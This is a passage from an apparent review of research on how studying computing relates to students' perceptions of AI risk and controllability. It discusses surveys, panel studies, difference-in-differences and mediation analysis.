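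The averages also hide how much the gap between the groups varied by scenario. The other students saw much less risk than computer science students in the smart-home assistant (2.22 against 3.13), but more in AI-enabled public surveillance (3.74 against 2.88). Some such gaps will arise by chance when a small group rates ten scenarios. Still, if Yu and colleagues had included more scenarios about surveillance and fewer about household gadgets, the computer science students might have looked less cautious than the others.

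The paper gives the scenario average for the whole sample as 3.10 in some places and 2.98 in others. Weighting the three groups by size gives (48 × 3.14 + 68 × 2.83 + 23 × 3.11) / 139 = 2.98, so 3.10 is probably an error. Using one figure rather than the other slightly changes the overall gap between explicit and scenario ratings, but not the comparison between subjects.

### Extinction risk

Unlike these two studies, *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) asked about human extinction. It asked students how far they agreed with the CAIS statement. The researchers invited all Harvard undergraduates to take part in April 2024 and received 326 responses. They excluded students who failed an attention check that told them to pick a particular answer. That left 273 students, of whom 98 had taken a computer science class on AI or machine learning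 and 175 had not.

About 40 percent of all the students agreed with the statement. Those who had taken an AI class agreed more often than those who had not (p = 0.005). They were also more likely to think that AI would surpass humans at nearly everything within 30 years (p = 0.024), and about half of them expected this. Both results pass the Bonferroni threshold for two tests (0.025), the second only narrowly.

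People may worry about extinction because they expect AI to become very capable. The experts in Brauner and colleagues' study were more sceptical than the public about both superhuman AI and a loss of human control. At Harvard, the students who had studied AI expected powerful systems sooner and took extinction more seriously. In both studies, the group with higher expectations of AI's capabilities was also more concerned. A sense of control need not have influenced either result.

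Students choose whether to take an AI class, and those who already thought AI would transform the world had a good reason to enrol. Sex may also have affected the comparison. Men were significantly more likely than women to expect AI to exceed human abilities within 30 years (p = 0.002). They also tended to agree more with the CAIS statement, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.053). If more men than women took AI classes, some of the apparent effect of the classes would be due to this difference between the sexes.

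Another concern is that two of the four authors belonged to the AI Safety Student Team, a Harvard group that worked on the survey with the undergraduate association. Its members are probably more likely than other students to take AI classes, agree with the CAIS statement and answer a survey about AI. Ten members would make up about a tenth of the 98 students who had taken an AI class. The organisers reduced this problem by advertising to every undergraduate and giving $10 gift cards to 100 randomly chosen respondents, but computer science students were still over-represented. If members did influence the result, it would reflect familiarity with AI safety more than technical expertise.

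Even the students who had studied AI seem less concerned than American voters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 percent of 1,001 voters agreed with the same sentence in a July 2023 YouGov poll. The Harvard average was about 40 percent, so if 70 percent of the AI students had agreed, only about 23 percent of the other students could have. A gap that wide would have produced a p-value far below 0.005, so the AI students must have agreed less often than the voters, though more often than their classmates. The size of the gap between the AI students and the voters is uncertain because the surveys were nine months apart and the Harvard questionnaire offered a neutral option. But a researcher who compared these students only with the public might have concluded that studying AI makes people less worried.

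When Hirabayashi and colleagues invited students to write down their biggest concerns about generative AI, 44 answers were about job losses and nine about extinction, so agreement with the CAIS statement didn't mean that extinction was students' main concern. About 45 percent of students worried that AI would harm their career plans, and the share was roughly the same for almost every type of career they were considering.

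### Support for using AI and for regulating it

Technical students stand out most clearly in their support for using AI. In April and May 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2023). The students were taking online master's degrees in computer science or analytics, and most also worked in technical jobs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call them experts, but only about 12 percent worked directly in AI, so they are better described as technology workers who had recently studied AI.

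All answers were on five-point scales. The technology workers scored 1.17 points higher than the public on support for using AI, and hardly any of them opposed it. They also scored 1.04 points higher on whether AI would benefit them personally and 0.82 points higher on whether it would benefit society.

The groups differed much less on governance. The technology workers were slightly more likely to agree that AI should be "carefully managed" (by 0.28 points), and the groups gave nearly the same answers on whether the government should regulate it (a difference of 0.02 points, p = 0.715). Enthusiasm for AI evidently did not make the technology workers think it needed less oversight. Someone who believes engineers can keep AI safe may still want rules requiring companies to let them do so.

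O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also asked about six uses of AI, describing a possible benefit and a possible harm of each. The technology workers strongly supported self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and the automation of work, while the public was divided on them. Both groups were wary of autonomous weapons, predictive policing and systems that personalise news and social media. The technology workers were slightly less likely than the public to think that this personalisation benefits society (by 0.16 points, p = 0.020). Loyalty to their industry does not easily explain this difference, because the industry earns a great deal from personalisation.

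The survey contained one statement close to the idea of control: "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". O'Shaughnessy and colleagues combined it with three other items into a measure of techno-scepticism, or general distrust of new technology. The technology workers scored about half a standard deviation lower on this measure, a moderate difference. This is consistent with technical people seeing technology as more controllable, but the other three items were about profit motives, worry about where technology is leading and discomfort with new technologies. A low score could also come from feeling comfortable with technology, without any view on whether people can manage it. None of the four items mentioned AI.

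The two groups also differed on every demographic characteristic that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured. The technology workers were younger, richer, more urban and more liberal than the public, and about 81 percent were men, compared with 49 percent of the public. Among the public, being male, young, well educated and well paid each predicted more support for using AI, so the technology workers might have been more favourable than average even if they had never studied computing. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from technical knowledge, the culture of AI training or these other differences.

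An older survey is the main evidence in this group for the view that technical people worry less. For *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Fifty-six percent of people with a computer science or engineering degree supported the development of AI, compared with 41 percent of all respondents. Participants also rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage 13 problems, from data privacy and hiring bias to an AI failure that kills at least a tenth of humanity. People with computing or engineering degrees rated every problem as less important than other people did.

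This result may mean that respondents with technical degrees thought the problems were unlikely or minor, or that they expected engineers to solve them without special attention from governments and company managers. Only the second view is a belief that AI can be controlled, and the question does not distinguish between the two.

Age could also account for some of the difference. About 85 percent of Americans over 73 considered each problem very important, compared with 40 percent of those under 38, and people with computing degrees may have been younger than average. When Zhang and Dafoe analysed all the demographic characteristics together, experience of computer science or programming still predicted support for developing AI. They do not list the degree itself among the significant predictors, perhaps because most people with such a degree can also program, which makes the two effects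 hard to separate.

Computing students surveyed more recently seem to think that AI needs attention from government. In autumn 2024, for *Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy*, Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 117 students in computer science courses at a large US public university and interviewed 13 of them. Fifty-nine percent disagreed that the government currently regulates AI adequately, and only a minority thought it was balancing innovation and user protection well. The study had no comparison group from other subjects, but these views resemble those of both the experts and the public in the Pew survey.

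The students also had a very favourable view of AI. Seventy-three percent thought that current AI tools bring more benefits than drawbacks, and 79 percent expected this of future tools. Yet nearly 70 percent worried about the ethical impact of current AI, and more than 75 percent about that of future AI. Weichert and Eldardiry had found the same mix of optimism and concern in a pilot survey of 41 machine learning students earlier that year (*Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy*).

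In the interviews, students disagreed about what regulation could achieve. Two doubted that the government had the expertise to regulate AI well. Another pointed out that companies had kept selling people's data despite laws against it, and did not know how much new rules would help. One wanted the government to regulate the organisations that build AI instead of the technology itself. Students who wanted more regulation therefore did not always believe that society could control AI through law.

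Weichert and colleagues also asked the students to choose up to two ethical impacts that worried them most now, and up to two that would be most important in the future. Students chose deepfakes and misinformation, data privacy, and bias less often for the future than for the present, with bias falling by 42 percent. They chose job losses, growing inequality, and effects on human emotions and behaviour more often. Weichert and colleagues suggest that students expect technical advances to solve the first group of problems, and they worry that students are leaving this work to someone else.

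If that reading is right, these students have the confidence popularly attributed to technical people, but only about harms that look like engineering problems. The evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the students whether engineers would solve these problems. Students could choose only two impacts, so growing worry about jobs would reduce the number who chose privacy even if they expected no progress on privacy.

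### Results by type of question

The table shows how technical students, or people with technical degrees, compared with others on each type of question. It leaves out Weichert and colleagues' surveys, which had no comparison group from other fields.

| Type of question | Study | Technical group compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Personal risk from particular uses of AI | Crockett and colleagues | Equal or higher, but no single difference survives correction |
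| Explicit risk ratings | Yu and colleagues | Higher |
| Scenario risk ratings | Yu and colleagues | No significant difference |
| Agreement with the CAIS statement | Hirabayashi and colleagues | Higher than other students |
| Importance of managing AI problems (2018) | Zhang and Dafoe | Lower |
| Willingness to adopt AI | Yu and colleagues | Higher |
| Support for using AI | O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Much higher |
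| Support for careful management | O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Slightly higher |
| Support for government regulation | O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | No difference |
| General distrust of technology | O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Lower |
| Whether people can control AI's harms | None | Not measured |

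## Separating the effect of study from who chooses to study

Any gap in attitudes between computing students and other students has two parts. One existed before anyone attended a lecture, because people who choose computing differ from people who choose history or nursing. The other develops during the degree:

observed difference = training effect + selection effect

Suppose a university asks its new students to rate their concern about AI from 1 to 5, and asks them again when they graduate. The numbers in this table are invented.

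| | At entry | At graduation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing students | 3.3 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| Other students | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Of the gap of 0.4 among graduating students, 0.3 was there before study began, so the degree accounts for only a quarter of it. A researcher who surveyed only the graduating students might conclude that studying computing had made people calmer by the full 0.4.

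Selection can also hide a training effect. If computing attracted students whose concern averaged 3.9, and the degree lowered it to 3.6, the average for everyone else, a survey at graduation would find no gap despite the 0.3 drop. Computing students in existing surveys are mostly at least as concerned as other people, but their courses may still have lowered their concern.

### Difference-in-differences

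If researchers have surveyed both groups before and after, they can estimate the training effect with a method called difference-in-differences:

training effect = (computing students after − computing students before) − (other students after − other students before)

In the invented example this gives (3.2 − 3.3) − (3.6 − 3.6) = −0.1.

The second bracket removes changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a widely reported AI accident raises every student's concern by 0.4 during the degree. Computing students now go from 3.3 to 3.6, and the others from 3.6 to 4.0. The formula still gives a training effect of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, but someone who looked only at the computing students would think their courses had made them more worried.

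This comparison works only if the two groups' views would have changed by the same amount had the computing students studied something else. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether it is plausible by surveying both groups more than once before university. If future computing students were already becoming less worried about AI while their classmates were not, the assumption is probably wrong.

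The assumption is especially doubtful for AI, because progress in AI affects computing students' career prospects more than most other students'. One university student in *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of generative AI in computing education, wrote that the technology's rapid improvement "makes me feel like I'm studying in a risky field". If news about AI that writes code frightens computing students more than nursing students, the formula's estimate of the effect of computing lectures will wrongly include that extra fear.

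The comparison group's studies also affect the estimate. Philosophy students who take a course on the ethics of AI may become more concerned about it, which would make studying computing appear to reduce concern by comparison. The method therefore estimates the effect of studying computing relative to studying the other subjects, rather than to not studying at all.

### Research designs from weakest to strongest

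| Design | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One-time comparison of subjects | Differences that researchers measure and adjust for, such as age or sex | Views that students held before they enrolled |
| Repeated surveys of new cohorts | A result peculiar to one year | News events, and changes in who enrols or replies |
| Before-and-after survey of one course | Earlier differences between those who take the course and those who don't, if the same people answer twice | News events, dropout, and effects of answering the same questions twice |
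| Panel that follows students in several subjects | Earlier differences between subjects, and events that affect all students alike | Events that affect one subject's students more, and uneven dropout |
| Chance variation in admission | Earlier differences of any kind, on average | Uneven dropout after admission |

The order applies when researchers carry out each design well. A panel that loses most of its members can be less informative than a careful one-time survey.

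### One-time comparisons and repeated surveys

Because Yu and colleagues and Hirabayashi and colleagues surveyed students only once, the differences they found may have existed before the students enrolled.

Comparing first-year with final-year students in the same subject doesn't fully avoid this problem. Both groups chose the subject, but the final-year group includes only those who stayed. *Disengaging or Disappearing*, a study of engineering students' sense of social responsibility, raises the possibility that seniors score lower partly because the most socially motivated students have left engineering.

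A small amount of dropout can noticeably change a group's average attitude even if no student changes their mind. Take 100 new students, of whom 20 rate their concern about AI at 5 and 80 rate it at 3, for an average of 3.4. If ten of the more worried students switch to another subject, the average falls to (10 × 5 + 80 × 3) / 90, or about 3.2.

Repeated surveys of new cohorts can show changes in attitudes over time. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports two surveys at the Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university, with 601 students in May 2023 and 862 in September 2024. The median rating of generative AI's benefit to the students' own field fell from 7 to 6. Because the surveys did not follow individuals, this fall does not show that more engineering education made students less enthusiastic.

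The timing of the surveys alone makes that conclusion unsafe. First-year students have nearly finished a year of university by May but have only just started in September, so the second group may have contained more people with almost no engineering education. The surveys were also sixteen months apart, during which AI was in the news and many students first used it for coursework.

Students in the 2024 survey also gave their "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Low and high estimates were associated with socioeconomic status but not with department, gender or type of degree. The 2023 survey did not include this question, so the results cannot show whether estimates had changed. The lack of a difference between departments is also weak evidence about technical study in general, since most students at an engineering university have technical training.

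Researchers could make better use of repeated surveys by comparing samples of the same entering class over time, such as first-year students in 2023 and third-year students in 2025. Changes in who enrols would then matter less, though dropout and news events would still be problems.

News and everyday experience can shift students' attitudes within a year or two. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), which tracks views of AI in higher education from 2024 to 2026, reports that students' interest in training on AI fell significantly at each new survey, although more of them were receiving it. A course that ran during those years could easily have coincided with a drop in interest it did not cause.

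A simpler approach is to ask students whether their views have changed. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?*, 318 students gave a clear answer. About half of those at colleges and universities said their attitude to generative AI had changed, and more of these had become negative than positive. That doesn't suggest that studying computing reassures people. But people often misremember their earlier opinions, and one student who felt that computer science had become a risky field was reacting to progress in AI rather than to anything a lecturer had taught.

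### Before-and-after studies of courses

Three recent studies surveyed people before and after teaching them about AI. None had a comparison group that skipped the teaching, so none can produce a difference-in-differences estimate.

The most technical of the three courses was a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder, which ran from January to May 2024. *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) describes how the course combined ethics with standard technical material. Students learned about regression, neural networks and decision trees, and built models to predict cancer survival and to judge job candidates from recordings of their interviews. In a team project, they built a system to detect depression from speech, tested it for bias and leaks of private information, and tried ways to reduce the bias.

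The researchers invited 86 students to take part. Thirty-eight answered the first survey and 66 the second, but only 33 answered both. Students rated 28 statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), and the researchers grouped most of the statements into four attitudes.

| Attitude | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should understand AI's output and control its use | 1.06 | 1.43 |
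| Unquestioning trust in AI, with little regard for privacy or fairness | −1.57 | −1.45 |
| Designers should consider ethics throughout a system's life | 2.49 | 2.38 |
| AI should benefit all social and economic groups equally | 0.95 | 1.33 |

None of the changes was statistically significant, whether the researchers compared the two groups of respondents or only the 33 students who answered twice. But a real change could easily fail to reach significance in a sample this small. The average for the first attitude rose by 0.37, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.8, which is compatible with both no change and a fairly large one. Agreement that designers should consider ethics had little room to rise because it began close to the maximum of 3.

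The first attitude differs from perceived controllability, although the two sound similar. It includes statements about what ought to happen, such as "Humans should have the last word over the decisions that the AI is making". A student could agree strongly and still expect companies to hand important decisions to AI. None of the 28 statements covered how likely or severe AI's harms are, or whether anyone can prevent them.

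The students' essays did become more thorough. Both surveys asked what questions or concerns they would have about three AI systems, including one that sorts job applications. The researchers scored how thoroughly each essay discussed the issues it raised, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (complex analysis). The average rose from 1.40 to 1.60 (p = 0.040), and by 0.29 among the 33 students who answered both surveys (p = 0.016). The researchers could not check whether students had used AI tools to write their essays.

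Jayapal and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and any of the four attitudes: students who analysed AI's problems in more depth did not hold noticeably different views about how people should design and use it. A technical course may therefore teach people to describe risks well without making them more or less worried. Because the course taught ethics alongside machine learning, even a clear change in attitudes could have come from either subject.

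A much shorter intervention produced the largest change in the three studies. *Evolving Perceptions and Practices* (Lee, Ji and colleagues, 2026) surveyed first-year engineering and computing students in 2024 and the new intake in 2025. The students heard one guest lecture about what generative AI can and cannot do, including the difference between fluent and accurate answers. They then wrote a reflective assignment without AI and repeated it with an AI tool of their choice.

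Students' average rating of AI's reliability rose from 3.13 to 4.40 in the 2024 cohort and from 3.49 to 4.37 in the 2025 cohort. Ratings of its helpfulness were already above 4 and did not change significantly. The researchers describe the rise in reliability ratings as "trust calibration", meaning that students learned how much trust AI deserves, but the study did not test whether students' trust matched how often the AI was right. The students may instead have been impressed by how well AI wrote a reflective essay, a task with few facts to get wrong.

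The researchers also suggest that teaching matters more than earlier experience, because the two cohorts started at different levels and finished at nearly the same one. The survey design could also explain this, since the questionnaires before and after the assignment were not identical, and a question worded in a way that leads to high ratings would produce a similar final average every year. The analysis compared group averages without matching each student's two answers, so changes in who replied could have contributed.

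Before hearing the lecture, new students in 2025 rated AI's reliability 0.36 points higher than new students had in 2024. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.063), but it suggests how much attitudes may change in a year without any teaching. Neither questionnaire measured concern about AI's wider harms or the belief that someone can control them.

The third course, "AI in Everyday Life", was for adults without a technical background. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*. The course was free and ran online from April to June 2025. Its eight units covered machine learning, image recognition, language models, search engines, personalised recommendations, bias and the European Union's AI Act. Participants also examined the AI applications they used themselves and judged whether these deserved their trust.

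Participants' positive attitudes toward AI rose from 3.79 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 5 (p = 0.031), about a sixth of a standard deviation. Their negative attitudes barely changed (2.73 to 2.76, p = 0.426). Their ratings of their own AI literacy rose more, from 3.78 to 4.06. They became more interested in using AI and more excited about it, but they did not become less uneasy.

Agreement with one negative statement, "Organizations use AI unethically", rose from 3.66 to 3.81 (p = 0.019). This was the only significant change among eight negative statements, but it isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 8 = 0.006. The negative scale mixes discomfort about the future with complaints about errors and spying, and the study reported no separate score for risk or for control.

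Dropout and self-selection limit how far these results apply. Of the 343 people who registered, 169 finished the course and answered both surveys. Most of the 13 dropouts who explained their decision cited a lack of time, but people who found the subject dull or disturbing may have been less likely to reply. Those who finished had chosen to study AI in their free time, and 72 percent held a master's degree.

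A compulsory course avoids one of these problems, because students cannot opt out. *Evolving Perceptions of AI* (2026) reports three surveys of management students during a compulsory analytics course at a Canadian university. By the end, the students felt more ready to use AI and were more aware of bias and of problems with the responsible use of data. As in the Cyprus-based course, students became more enthusiastic without becoming less concerned.

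Students on these courses also used AI, and that experience alone can change attitudes. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes an experiment in courses on Python programming and game theory that compared students who had AI help with a control group who studied the same material without it. Willingness to use AI rose most clearly among Python students who had AI help but engaged with it only to a limited extent. Worry that AI reduces contact between people changed little in either group. Computing students now use AI a great deal during their degrees, so a study that followed them would need to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of learning how it works.

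### Panels of engineering students

A course lasts a few months, while a degree may change how students see their profession and their duties to the public. The closest long-term evidence comes from panel studies of engineering students, which measured concern for public welfare instead of attitudes toward AI.

The sociologist Erin Cech followed students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Olin College and Smith College. *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), her early analysis of 245 of them, found that they came to see social questions as less important to a successful career. On a five-point scale of importance, their rating for understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 in the first year to 3.94 in the third, and their rating for understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28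 to 3.55. Their rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell only slightly, from 4.31 to 4.19.

The students' personal values changed less. Cech averaged the importance they gave to improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need. On a four-point scale, this average fell from 2.90 in the first year to 2.72 in the fourth. Part of the larger drop in the career questions may have come from students learning that employers reward other things.

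The better-known analysis, Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), covered 326 students from the same colleges, some of whom answered again 18 months after graduating. In an interview for *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), published by the American National Society of Professional Engineers, Cech said that concern had declined on all four measures and was still lower among graduates working as engineers. She attributed the decline to an engineering culture that treats social questions as separate from "real" technical work, but added that the sample was too small for the study to be conclusive.

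Cech's study has no comparison group from other subjects. Perhaps all students become less idealistic between 18 and 22, in which case difference-in-differences would give a training effect of zero. To get around this, Cech asked the engineering students how much their programmes emphasised ethics, policy and a broad education. In the 2010 analysis, concern for public welfare fell less among students who reported more emphasis on these areas. Cech calls this causal, but a student who cares about public welfare may choose more courses on it and notice it more in lectures. The models explained only about 4 to 6 percent of the variation in how much students' overall scores changed.

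Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, surveyed a later panel of students at four other American universities in 2015, 2017 and 2019. They found almost no change on a scale very similar to Cech's measure of personal values. The average went from 2.97 to 2.95, compared with a fall from 2.94 to 2.74 in Cech's 2014 article.

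News events may explain part of the difference. The importance students placed on promoting racial understanding fell from 2.59 to 2.20 in Cech's early analysis but rose significantly in the later panel. Howland and colleagues note that their study spanned the 2016 presidential election and a period of intense debate about race in the United States. If national politics can raise students' concern about a social issue during an engineering degree, news about AI could also raise their concern about AI risk.

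Only 226 of the 757 original participants answered all three surveys. The researchers found no significant differences between these students' starting scores and those of the rest, but the missing students' views may still have changed differently later. The final survey also excluded anyone who had left engineering and technology, so it missed students whom engineering culture might have driven away.

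One of Howland and colleagues' questions, which comes fairly close to the idea of control, asked whether surprising and risky uses of new technologies are "completely the responsibility of people who use them". Significantly more students disagreed at the end of their degrees than at the start. They seem to have become more willing to hold someone besides the user responsible, perhaps including engineers, though someone can be responsible for a harm without being able to prevent it.

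A third panel included students outside engineering, who made up 41 percent of the final sample. In *Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development*, Schiff, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed the class that entered Georgia Tech in 2017, and did so again in 2021. Of the 845 students who answered the first survey, 124 were in the final sample. Their awareness of social problems and views on professional skills barely changed. Their sense of obligation to help society through their work, which the researchers call professional connectedness, fell from 5.65 to 5.43 on a scale that goes up to 7.

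These averages combine engineers with everyone else, so they don't measure the effect of engineering education. Splitting the sample into engineers and non-engineers would not cleanly separate technical from non-technical students either, because Georgia Tech teaches computer science outside its engineering college. The non-engineers may include many programmers.

Schiff and colleagues interviewed 19 students and found that their confidence in their ability to bring about social change tended to decline as graduation approached, sometimes after an internship. One computer science student had become "a lot more cynical" about the technology industry and her ability to influence it. The sense of control that weakened in these students was over an industry rather than over AI systems.

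### The missing panel on AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a panel study that follows both computing students and students of other subjects and asks them about AI risk. We therefore don't know whether studying computing changes how risky or how controllable students think AI is.

A useful panel would have to be large. Suppose the changes in students' ratings of AI risk during their degrees have a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale. Researchers would need about 1,570 students in each group at the end to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a training effect of 0.1 points, as in the invented example. They would need about 175 in each group for an effect of 0.3 points. The Georgia Tech panel, with 124 students in total, would probably miss either effect.

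The same problem arose in research on whether studying economics makes people selfish. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that economics students cooperated less than others in a game where each player can gain by betraying the other. It was unclear whether economics had taught them to behave this way or attracted people who already did. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) examined whether students at the University of Zurich gave to two charitable funds, a choice they made each semester. Economics students gave less than others even before their first lectures, and studying economics did not widen the gap. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) found a similar selection effect among economics students at the University of Washington, but students of other subjects became less likely to donate after taking economics courses. An introductory computing course could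 likewise have more effect on students of other subjects than a computer science degree has on students who arrived with firm views about technology.

### Chance variation in admission

A lottery for places would deal with selection more directly than a panel. If 400 students apply for an AI course with 200 places and the university draws names at random, the winners and losers will have the same views on average before the course begins. If their views later differ by more than chance would produce, that is evidence of a training effect. Researchers should compare everyone who won a place with everyone who lost, including winners who never attended, because those who drop out may differ from those who stay.

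Such lotteries are rare, but Dutch medical schools used them for decades, giving applicants with better school grades a higher chance of a place. Where universities admit students by exam score instead, researchers can compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, since a difference of a mark or two is largely luck.

This design would understate the course's effect, because some applicants who were turned away would learn about AI elsewhere. The result would also apply only to people who wanted to take the course and, with an exam cutoff, only to those who scored near it.

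## How knowledge and confidence affect the sense of control

According to popular belief, familiarity with AI makes people feel that it can be controlled, and this feeling lowers their concern. Studying computing could also make people calmer simply because they get used to AI, without making it seem more controllable. Researchers have tested parts of the popular explanation, but mostly among people who don't study computing. They also tend to ask about respondents' own careers or willingness to use AI, and the answers are weak evidence of whether respondents think engineers or society can prevent AI's harms.

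### Real control and the illusion of control

Knowledge can give a person real control. Suppose a bank's fraud-detection program starts blocking the cards of customers who travel abroad. A customer can only phone the bank and complain. An engineer who works on the program can check which payments it gets wrong, discover that its training data contained few foreign purchases, retrain it and test whether the errors have stopped. She has good reason to worry less than the customer does, but only about faults she can detect and repair in time.

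People can also become more confident without gaining any control. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer used the name "illusion of control" for people's expectation that they will succeed at a game of chance more often than the odds justify. She argued that it arises when the game resembles a task that takes skill, for example because the player makes choices or is familiar with the materials. In one of her experiments, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their own ticket and others were handed one. When later asked to sell their tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another experiment, people were more reluctant to exchange their ticket for one in a lottery with better odds if their own ticket carried familiar letters instead of strange symbols.

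A programmer who picks an AI model, writes its instructions and works with it every day may come to feel that she knows what it will do. Some of that feeling is justified, because her instructions do change the output. Some may be an illusion, because she cannot tell from months of good results how the model will behave in a situation she has never tried. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare how well programmers can predict or correct a model with how well they think they can.

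Computing students who doubt their own skills seem more likely to fear being replaced by AI. *Bridging the Digital Divide*, by Melo, Araújo and colleagues, analysed a 2023 survey of 178 Brazilian students, most of them in computer science and related programmes. It found that 42.9 percent of computer engineering students worried about replacement, compared with 13.9 percent of those studying data science and AI. More than half of the students who had difficulty finding errors in code written by a language model were worried. Students who memorised material were about twice as likely to worry as those who said they learned the concepts.

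Finding errors in AI-written code gives people real control, so these results fit the idea that skill reduces fear. Melo and colleagues attribute the difference between programmes to teaching. Computer engineering students take one compulsory AI course, in their eighth semester, while data science and AI students take three, starting in their fourth. But students who choose a degree in AI presumably expect to earn a living from it, and may have been less afraid from the start. Fear also did not fall steadily during the degree. It affected 5.6 percent of students in the third quarter of their degree, but 25 percent of those in the final quarter, who would soon be looking for jobs.

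The students rated their own ability to find errors, so the survey can't distinguish skill from confidence. The percentages are also rough, because Melo and colleagues used an algorithm to group students with similar answers, kept five of the eight groups it produced, and ran no significance tests. AI-written code has improved a great deal since 2023, so being able to catch its mistakes may reassure programmers less today.

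### Testing control as a link in the chain

Researchers can test whether a sense of control connects familiarity to concern with a method called mediation analysis. It divides the chain into two steps. Path a is the effect of the cause, here familiarity, on perceived control. Path b is the effect of perceived control on perceived threat among people who are equally familiar with AI. Multiplying them gives the indirect effect, which is the part of familiarity's influence that passes through control:

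indirect effect = a × b

Familiarity may also affect perceived threat in other ways, for example by showing people how useful AI is, and the total effect is the sum of all these routes. If the popular belief is right, familiarity makes people feel more in control (path a is positive), and feeling in control lowers perceived threat (path b is negative). The product of the two paths is then negative, so familiarity lowers perceived threat through the sense of control. But if learning how neural networks work makes people feel less in control, path a is also negative. The product is then positive, and familiarity raises perceived threat through the same route.

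Liang and Du (2026), in *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, applied this method to a survey of 548 humanities and social science students at Chinese universities. They measured five possible causes of perceived threat. The closest to familiarity was "human–AI relationship experience", which includes whether students agree that the AI system they often use usually understands what they mean. Another was AI self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to use AI tools.

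Students whose experience with AI was one standard deviation better scored 0.329 standard deviations higher on perceived control (path a). Students one standard deviation higher on perceived control scored 0.135 standard deviations lower on perceived threat (path b). The indirect effect is the product of the two paths, 0.329 × −0.135, or about −0.044. Liang and Du give −0.045, presumably because they multiplied unrounded figures. Path b is the same for all five causes.

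| Cause | Path a | Indirect effect through control | Total effect on perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good experience with AI systems | 0.329 | −0.045 | −0.218 |
| Confidence in using AI tools | 0.177 | −0.024 | −0.190 |
| Belief that effort improves ability | 0.240 | −0.033 | −0.092 |
| Anxiety about using AI | −0.145 | 0.020 | 0.147 |
| Having too much work | −0.280 | 0.038 | 0.494 |

All five indirect effects are statistically significant and their signs are consistent with the popular belief, but the effects are small. An indirect effect of −0.045 standard deviations is about 0.07 points on the seven-point threat scale. Control accounts for roughly a fifth of the total effect of good experience with AI and an eighth of the total effect of confidence in using it.

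Other factors predicted perceived threat much better. Students felt more threatened if they thought adapting to AI was not worth the effort (coefficient 0.341). Having too much work, which need not involve AI, had the largest total effect. Liang and Du's model explained 41.9 percent of the variation in perceived threat without perceived control, and 42.9 percent with it.

The students answered only once, so the causal directions in the model are assumptions. Feeling threatened by AI may make a student feel powerless, and a generally pessimistic student may report both little control and a large threat. An experiment that randomly assigned some students to a course on AI would show whether the course changed their sense of control, but not whether sense of control affects perceived threat (path b). To test that path, a researcher would have to change people's sense of control directly and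 see whether the threat they perceive changes.

The wording of the questions matters even more here. A typical control item was "Many AI-related changes affecting my learning and future career are beyond my control", and agreeing with it counted as lower perceived control. A typical threat item was that AI may reduce the student's opportunities for work. Both items concern the student's own prospects, and this overlap may have made the measures look more closely related than control and threat really are.

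These results therefore do not show that people worry less when they trust engineers to control AI. A law student who believes that engineers have AI completely under control could feel more threatened as a result, because an AI legal assistant that reliably follows instructions is a stronger competitor than one that invents cases. Liang and Du also note that computing students may judge threats differently because they are more familiar with the technology.

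### Confidence that exceeds knowledge

If a computing course raises students' subjective knowledge (what they believe they know) more than their objective knowledge, they may feel more in control than they are. Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking without knowing*, studied how such unjustified confidence affects blackjack players. Players bet that they can get closer to 21 points than the dealer without going over. Skilful choices improve their chances, but they can't control which card comes next.

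In the first study, 118 American students answered 40 questions about the best move in a given situation and stated how sure they were of each answer. They were 80 percent confident on average but answered only 62 percent correctly, and all but four were overconfident. Those who knew more were somewhat more confident, but the correlation was just 0.30, so a person's confidence was a poor guide to what they knew.

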